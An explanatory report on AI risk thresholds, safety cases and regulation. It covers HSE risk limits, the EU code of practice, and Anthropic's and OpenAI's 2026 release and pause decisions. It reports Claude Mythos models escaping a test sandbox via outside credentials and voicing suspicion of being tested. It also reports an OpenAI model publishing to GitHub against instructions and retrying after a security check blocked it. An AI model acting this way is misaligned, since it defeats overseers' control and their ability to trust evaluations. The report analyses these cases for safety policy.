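Flaws of this kind occur in expert work. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

The calculation needs an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, which is hard to obtain. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this estimate should be the risk a sensible person would assign without the argument. For scheming, people disagree widely about that figure. A committee can still use the formula to check whether a claimed risk of 1 in a million is too low for anyone's confidence in the argument to justify.

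External review can lower the chance of a flaw in the safety argument, and a second safeguard can lower the harm if a flaw remains. In the example, if a monitor stopped nine in ten of the disasters made possible by a flawed argument, the total risk would fall from 11 to about 2 in a million.

Containment has a similar effect. If researchers studied the same model behind barriers with a 4% chance of failing, the total risk would be about 0.44 in a million. Under a limit of 1 in a million, the safety case would be strong enough for contained research but not for release. This assumes that the barriers are equally reliable whether or not the argument is sound. A model that is stealthier than its tests showed might also be better at escaping. If it had a 40% chance of escaping, the risk from the research would be about 4 in a million, above the limit.

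## Risk limits from nuclear plants to the EU code for AI

The last example used an invented limit of 1 in a million. Before a developer can compare a model's estimated risk with a real limit, somebody has to choose that limit and defend it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, did this for nuclear power in 1988. Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, had recommended that HSE publish guidelines so that the public could debate them. HSE revised the guidelines in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), after receiving comments and the report of a second inquiry.

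### Tolerable and acceptable risk

HSE distinguishes between a tolerable risk and an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and trust someone to control it and keep reducing it. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is. This gives three regions of risk. Above an upper limit, the regulator refuses the activity whatever its benefits. Below a much lower level, nobody has to spend more on precautions. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a duty known as ALARP.

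HSE expressed the boundaries as one person's yearly risk of death:

| Yearly risk | Use | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for a member of the public, from any large industrial plant | Ten times stricter than for workers, and equal to the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
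| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station | An inquiry had proposed it, and HSE thought new stations could achieve it |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | About the risk of being electrocuted at home, which does not change how people behave |

The ALARP duty applies to risks between the limits. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, which is below the upper limit, and a new filter would halve that risk. Over 40 years, the filter would prevent about one death. Operators can refuse a safety measure only when its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, so if a prevented death is worth £2 million, the operator would probably have to buy the filter for £3 million but could refuse at £100 million.

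HSE based its figures mainly on risks that people already ran. Those risks are a weak basis for the public limit, since drivers choose to drive and people living near a plant may gain little from it. HSE recognised that people want risks imposed by others to be much smaller than risks they choose, and it held that the people who bear the risk should make the final judgment.

It also allowed for dangers that engineers could not calculate. In 1988 it estimated the yearly chance of an uncontrolled release of radioactivity at about 1 in a million, then widened the estimate to as much as 1 in 100,000, mainly because human error was hard to predict.

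British regulators later used the three regions outside nuclear power. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major chemical accidents could happen, traces its approach to the 1992 document.

An AI developer would be wrong to apply the looser limit for workers to contained research and internal deployment if the worst outcome were the model escaping or its weights being stolen. Although the developer's own staff are closest to the model, most of the victims would be members of the public.

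Limits on one person's risk are also of little use for judging disasters that kill thousands, and regulators set separate limits for these. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey of industries and countries found acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so an AI developer has no standard figure to copy.

### From a limit on risk to a limit on ability

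The survey appears in a proposal for AI by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because a limit on harm addresses what society cares about. But because abilities are easier to measure, they recommend that developers use both:

1. Choose a risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which sets out the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
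3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold unless the developer added safeguards, and use it to help set the capability threshold.
4. Rely mainly on the capability threshold when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Choosing the risk limit first makes it harder for a company to decide, after a bad result, that the risk was acceptable all along. It also lets the company treat different dangers consistently, since capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons could otherwise permit very different amounts of harm. Koessler and colleagues found that in 2024 companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, not how likely it was to do so.

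The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose society will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody carries out a particular kind of catastrophic attack, and that ten groups attempt one each year. If each attempt has a probability *s* of success, the yearly risk is about 10*s*, so:

10*s* ≤ 1/10,000

*s* ≤ 1/100,000

If, without AI, 1 attempt in a million would succeed and the yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000, the risk reaches the limit of 1 in 10,000 when AI multiplies the success rate by ten.

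Evaluators cannot measure that increase directly, but they can measure how much a model helps with parts of the task. Suppose an attack has five stages that must all succeed, and a model improves the chance of completing each stage by the same factor. A tenfold increase overall then needs a factor of only about 1.6 per stage, because 1.6⁵ is about 10. If 20% of unaided novices can complete a stage, the model reaches the limit once about 32% can complete it with the model's help, which might seem a modest improvement to someone who looked at that stage alone.

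The test should trigger safeguards before that point. If the model's real effect could be twice the measured one, and might grow by half before the next tests, the developer should act when it measures a 3.3-fold increase. That equals raising the success rate at each stage from 20% to about 25%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. A developer could therefore set a sensible threshold but be unable to tell whether a model had crossed it.

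### Different steps, different thresholds

The tenfold figure assumes that every attacker can use the model without restriction, as they could with published weights. If a filter stopped 90% of attackers from getting any help, the average increase in their success rate would be:

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × *M*)

where *M* is the increase for those who get past the filter. This average reaches 10 when *M* is 91. The same calculation gives a threshold for each kind of access:

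| Access to the model | Increase in success at which the risk reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| Published weights | 10-fold |
| Hosted, with a filter that stops half of attackers | 19-fold |
| Hosted, with a filter that stops 90% of attackers | 91-fold |
| Contained research, with a 4% chance that attackers obtain the model | 226-fold |

The last three figures are only as reliable as the evidence about the filter or the containment. An average can also hide how bad a failure would be. If attackers obtained a model that made them 226 times as likely to succeed, the yearly risk would rise to about 1 in 440, and a cautious society might want a limit on that figure too.

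### How uncertain inputs undermine the result

The number of attempts and the success rate without AI are both guesses. If each could be three times too high or too low, the permitted increase in the success rate ranges from about 1.1-fold to 90-fold. A developer could release a very capable model without safeguards under the 90-fold limit, while almost any useful help from a model would break the 1.1-fold limit.

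AI could also change the number of attempts. If a model made an attack look easy enough for 30 groups to try each year instead of ten, each group's success rate could rise only 3.3-fold before the risk exceeded the limit.

Experience would not show which guess was right. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 years without an attack to establish with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000. Developers can learn something from failed attempts and small incidents, but intelligence agencies hold much of the evidence about who wants to carry out an attack.

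The limit can be ambiguous. When AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually apply the limit to the increase that AI causes. This choice hardly matters in the example, where the permitted multiple would rise from 10 to 11, but it matters more when companies compete. If each of five developers could add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, together they could add 1 in 2,000. A developer that counted its rivals' models as part of the existing danger might also consider its own contribution negligible, and its rivals could reason the same way.

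For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, but not determine them. They suggest, for example, that a company that exceeds one could have to notify its board or run deeper evaluations. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that a risk estimate suggests is too loose, if the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. But companies can use the same uncertainty to produce low estimates. Regulators could make this harder by requiring outside assessors, or by having different people estimate each stage of an attack so that nobody can easily influence the overall estimate.

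The calculation is more useful for choosing what to research than for deciding whether to release a model. In the example, a threefold error in the number of attempts changes the estimate as much as a threefold error in the success rate, so research on attackers could improve the estimate as much as another test of the model.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties are mandatory, and developers can show they meet them by voluntarily following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted.

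A developer that signs the EU code must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. For each of the four, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

HSE fixed an acceptable level of risk, but the code does not. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers choose their own level but must do so in advance, so that they cannot relax it just before a release. They must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, though a label such as "moderate" can be enough. A developer could follow this procedure and still choose a limit that the people exposed to the risk would reject.

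It must also keep a safety margin to allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the evaluators did not draw out its full abilities, and that people get around the safeguards. The code does not specify how large the margin should be. In the example above, acting at a 3.3-fold increase instead of a tenfold one would allow for the first two.

### Before release, during development and in internal use

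Before placing a model on the EU market, a developer must carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must also finalise the general policy behind these decisions, which the code calls a framework, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

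The developer then explains its decision in a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models. The report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also contain at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant evaluation. These requirements would fix some of the weaknesses reviewers found in Google DeepMind's safety case, which did not specify, for example, what changes would invalidate it.

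A developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval of the report, whereas a US drug company has to wait for the FDA's decision. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the report by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days later, with a shorter interim one in the meantime.

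The developer is supposed to apply the same standard of acceptable risk during development and internal use, since the code allows it to continue developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. But it needs less evidence at these stages and can run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points chosen in advance, for example after a certain amount of training or when more people gain access. It should test more thoroughly if a result is worrying. The code requires the full assessment at release and after important changes, so a developer could use a model internally for months before it had to give the AI Office a complete account.

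This is a reasonable division when containment is strong and a run is easy to stop. It is less reasonable when staff give a powerful model broad access to the company's systems, because the lighter tests may then be the main evidence that the access is safe.

After release, the developer must generally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. If it changes a model in a way that undermines the original justification, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the changed version. It must also give some independent evaluators free access, and it may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, which helps preserve those tests as held-out evidence.

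### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the code had recommended 100.

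The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and these reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

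In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Requests for information come before formal proceedings. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. That would be the first real test of whether a small public team can check a developer's claim that its risks are acceptable.

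### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal deployment as well as release. The state can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and largely follows California's approach. Neither state requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, so both laws depend heavily on what companies promise in their frameworks.

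### What twelve companies have promised

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, published a study of those promises, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

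Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%:

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Responsibility and oversight | 20% | 75% |

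The gap is largest for responsibility and oversight, where companies could copy practices that other industries have used for decades. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Copying would help least with analysing risks, perhaps because some of the necessary methods do not exist yet.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored close to zero on plans for finding dangers outside the familiar categories. On loss of control, they tended to describe research directions instead of safeguards.

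These percentages measure the companies' written commitments rather than their safety, so a careless company could outscore a careful one by promising more. Stelling and colleagues based the scores on their own judgment and on a standard that one of them had helped to write. Their quotations are stronger evidence than the totals, because anyone can check whether a company has promised to pause or only said that it "may consider" doing so.

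### Imperfect commitments and vague ones

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky defended making if-then commitments before the necessary tests and safeguards were mature. Such a commitment is a promise to delay development or deployment if a model reaches a capability threshold before the required safeguards are in place. He accepted that the first versions would be rough, but he thought AI might advance too quickly for companies to spend many years developing standards, as other industries had. By starting early, companies could find out which tests they lacked and improve their commitments with practice. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he had a personal stake in one of the companies that pioneered this approach, but his argument does not depend on that company's good intentions.

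Critics object that a vague limit does not constrain companies. If a company promises to pause "as appropriate", no evaluation result can show that it broke the promise. Several companies also measure a model's risk relative to their competitors' models, so all of them could lower their standards together without any of them breaking a rule. A company that is free to revise a commitment can weaken it just as it becomes hard to keep. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear explanation, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped part of its pledge to pause.

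A rough commitment can still be useful for planning research. A company that promises safeguards for any model that could help novices make biological weapons has a reason to develop a test for that ability, even if it has not yet decided what score would trigger the safeguards. But a release committee cannot use the commitment until someone sets that score.

Karnofsky's case for revision is strongest when a company publishes each change with its reasons and makes the change before it has the next model's results. If a company loosens a limit after a model has exceeded it, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the result caused the change. The EU code requires developers to report each change, with its reasons, to the AI Office.

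## Anthropic's Claude models and dangers that cannot be ruled out

A company that sets a capability threshold has to decide what to do when its tests don't show whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that the threshold covered models that would make it much easier for someone to get or use weapons of mass destruction, such as biological or nuclear ones. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model under the stronger safeguards it had promised for models that had.

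### The doubt about Claude Opus 4

In one test, people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk.

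The result was below both figures, but only slightly below the first. If the internet group had averaged 22%, the same 63% would have been a 2.9-fold improvement. Anthropic also considered its two figures very uncertain. In addition, a good written plan does not show that its author could carry it out.

Under its existing policy, Anthropic could keep using its ordinary safeguards only if it showed that a model was far enough below the threshold. Otherwise, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of weapons work, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Under a rule that required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 without these safeguards, much as NASA's managers launched Challenger because nobody could prove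 that the seals would fail.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the stronger safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, mostly from computing power and wrongly refused requests, and prevent a loss of 20 units if the model has crossed the threshold. If *q* is the probability that it has, leaving the safeguards off has an expected loss of 20*q*, so the company should use them whenever *q* is above 1/20, or 5%. At 40%, the expected loss from leaving them off would be 8 units, but a company that waited until it was 95% sure that the model had crossed the threshold would still leave them off.

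The rule was fairly easy to follow because Anthropic could add the safeguards and still release the model. If the only precaution had been to abandon the release, a loss of 15 units, that precaution would have been justified only when *q* was above 75%.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Written tests do not show whether a novice could use good advice in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models, and gave them laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus from its genetic material.

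Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the whole procedure, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything between AI cutting the chance of finishing to about a fifth and AI nearly tripling it. If AI had doubled the chance, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about one time in four.

More people completed individual tasks, so Hong and colleagues also combined the results for those. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a project in which three such tasks must all succeed, with the same effect on each, the estimate would rise to 2.7 times as likely, and the range would widen to between 0.4 and 18. That range includes the tenfold limit from the invented example of deriving a threshold from risk.

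The trial is a good guide to what to study next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They could also learn more from each person by recording how far that person got, because partial success is more common than finishing. Opus 4 greatly improved written plans in Anthropic's test, so it would also be useful to find out which practical problems remain when the advice is good.

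A release committee could not use the trial to clear a newer model, because the volunteers used models from mid-2025 and later models may be better at working out why an experiment has failed. An alarming result would not have justified rejecting a newer model either, since its safeguards might block the advice that had helped the volunteers. The trial also studied only novices, so it provides no evidence about how much AI helps trained virologists, a question that became more important to Anthropic's decisions in 2026.

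### Limited access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Amodei wrote in June that the model had revealed "very real risks to cybersecurity", including possible disruption of finance and critical infrastructure. The skill that creates these risks can also help a software company repair its products before criminals attack them. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that each round of work with Claude models in 2026 had left fewer and subtler bugs to find (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

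Limited access changes both the benefit and the loss in the threshold formula. In the earlier example, general release had a benefit of 1 and a possible loss of 99, so the threshold was 1%. Suppose that giving a system only to vetted organisations provides half the benefit and reduces the possible loss to 5% of its former size, or 4.95. The threshold is then:

0.5/(0.5 + 4.95) ≈ 9%

This is between the 1% limit for general release and the 20% limit for contained research with a 4% chance of failure. A committee could give the vetted organisations, but not the public, a system with a 5% probability of being unsafe.

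According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei said the company probably lost a large part of its lead over competitors by waiting. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

Anthropic has continued to offer one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. When Fable blocks a request in one of these fields, an older and less capable model answers instead. Business customers can also use a security product that scans their code with Mythos, without getting direct access to the model. Because the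 model is the same but the users and safeguards differ, Anthropic can use one capability evaluation for several release decisions.

Vetted users have little reason to attack the classifiers, so the developer still needs red-teaming before general release to learn whether a determined attacker could get past them. Limited access also doesn't stop someone from stealing the weights.

Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some dangerous ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many affected harmless work, but kept blocking subjects such as virology and toxicology. Suppose that 100 of every million biology requests are dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 95 of those along with 2% of the harmless ones. It would block about 20,000 harmless requests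 to stop 95 dangerous ones. A looser classifier might spare 17,000 of the harmless requests but let through 5 more dangerous ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage those 5 could do, which the developer cannot learn by counting blocks.

### The next weapons threshold

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity makes new weapons hard to develop. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

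Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold. It acted on that judgment and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. With Opus 4, uncertainty about whether the model had crossed a threshold had been enough for the company to treat it as though it had. Anthropic had also recently changed the threshold for Mythos 5.1. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for new chemical and biological weapons and for automating AI research.

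Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November, by having teams use it on research problems for 16 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results. Of the 32 participants in two of the scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were.

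Thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have counted as reaching it. He also doubted that the method would detect a dangerous model in time. The first objection is serious for release decisions, because without a number set in advance, a rise from 8.4 days to 15 can seem modest, and so can the next rise. Researchers can still use the results, which show that feasibility and judgment are the weaknesses to watch in later models.

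Thezvi disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold for AI research. He thought the company could not be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below it, because METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, but he considered the two models reasonably close in ability. If Anthropic had applied the rule it used for Opus 4, the top of METR's range would have mattered more than the middle.

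Behavioural tests left a different doubt. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The 3.1% still amounts to more than 50 escapes that researchers can study. For a release committee, the improvement is less reassuring than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

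### What changed about pausing

Anthropic had also promised to halt training of any model that crossed a set threshold unless it was sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this rule as a binary trigger. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to replace this trigger with more flexible responses. It still promised to add safeguards and publish its safety evaluations, but no longer promised to halt training.

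Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was competition. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

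This argument reduces the loss that a company counts against its own decision. If there is a 90% chance that a competitor would cause the same harm anyway, the company adds only a tenth of the 99-unit loss, or 9.9 units, by proceeding, and its threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. If every competitor made the same calculation, all of them could release systems with a 5% probability of being unsafe, which none of them would have released as the only developer.

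A better argument for treating a pause differently from a classifier is that a developer that paused for every danger it could not rule out might have to stop almost permanently. Evaluations cannot prove that a dangerous ability is absent, so the number of dangers a developer cannot rule out will grow as models improve. The developer can avoid this problem without giving up every commitment to pause if it matches its response to the probability and size of the danger, as in the 15-unit example above.

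A promise to pause is also most valuable when competition makes it hard to keep. Criticism of Anthropic grew during the year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still promises to stop if he comes to believe that building AI safely is impossible. Under that promise, Anthropic needs evidence of danger before it stops, whereas the rule it applied to Opus 4 required evidence of safety before it could use weaker safeguards. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks for a much better safety case, objecting that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find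 out if he was wrong.

### The delays of November 2026

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, also describes several delays that Anthropic had chosen or planned. They apply to different steps:

| Step | What Anthropic did | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Paused releases of new frontier models | To improve the classifiers that detect misuse |
| Internal deployment | Limited the use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |
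| Next training run | Moved the start from November to January | To improve alignment and the security of the weights |
| Research on more capable AI | Planned a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model | To slow the use of AI to improve AI |

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage about the first two delays. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Better classifiers would matter most for general release, because they stop outsiders from misusing a model. They would protect a model in training much less, because a thief could take the weights and run them without any classifier.

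Holding a model back from internal use can be as important as holding it back from release. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that some kinds of misalignment were more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its own use of its models than through customers' use.

The six-week training delay applied to a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to train, although some news reports described it as a delayed release. Amodei said the delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and began moving more than 100 others, Nolan reports. That work is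 better evidence of greater caution than the six weeks alone, although the number of issues does not show how serious they were.

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished the first stage of training for some models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. But it accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

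Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the 14-day wait will begin after Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, staff may use the model for work on alignment, security and safety, but not for research that aims to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The wait could give evaluators time to examine a model before it affects its successors. However, the company decides which projects count as safety research, and the same experiment can improve both safety and capability.

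Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects of these delays with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because other research would continue, though Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the automation of AI research, full automation would come about two weeks later, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that a short, repeated wait before research could slow progress more than one longer delay to a training run.

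Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much a slowdown should depend on evaluations. Amodei would prefer the government to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities, because this would reward companies for making their models safer. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. He expects that disputes over blocking particular models will be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Regulators could enforce his limit without deciding whether a particular model was safe, but it would slow companies that had made their models safer as much as those that had not.

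## OpenAI's models of 2026 and the clearance for training, internal use and release

OpenAI also paused training in 2026 and withheld a model it had been preparing for release. Its policy sets different conditions for developing a dangerous model and for deploying one. Four decisions that year show how the company applied these conditions.

### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI wants to prevent severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each area has two capability thresholds:

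| Level | Danger | Example in cybersecurity | When safeguards are due |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Existing kinds of severe harm become much more likely | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Before deployment |
| Critical | A new kind of threat appears, with no ready precedent | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | During development too, even if OpenAI plans no release |

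The table slightly simplifies the division. A High model also needs protection against theft while OpenAI develops it, and a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels because a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. A High model is mainly dangerous once criminals or terrorists can use it, so a developer that keeps it secure can finish the safeguards while studying it. A Critical model could do great damage before release, for example by breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure or speeding up AI research so much that people could no longer check the results. Containment of such a model is more likely to fail, which lowers the threshold for research towards the one for release.

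The framework requires OpenAI to halt development if it has not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs. The framework also treats the result of any single capability test as a lower limit on what a model can do.

The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticised OpenAI's restructuring as a loss for the public, the committee is supposed to be able to halt a release. OpenAI's announcements of the first three decisions below do not mention the committee or name the people who decided.

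### A long-running model in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes faults that appeared when staff began using a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI, the existing evaluations had not revealed these faults. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying.

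In one exercise, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the task instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model published them on GitHub, although its environment was supposed to prevent this. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem and kept trying after a security check blocked its first attempt.

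OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to the model. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole session rather than each action separately. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI then restored limited access.

OpenAI's evidence for restoring access came partly from replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to the same incidents, so these were not held-out tests. But in the first several weeks of renewed use, it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards and found that better results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in practice.

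This was reasonable evidence for letting a limited number of staff use a model that OpenAI could withdraw, but it would have been poor evidence for a general release, because far more people would then have given the model tasks unlike the ones in the replay.

### The training pause of August

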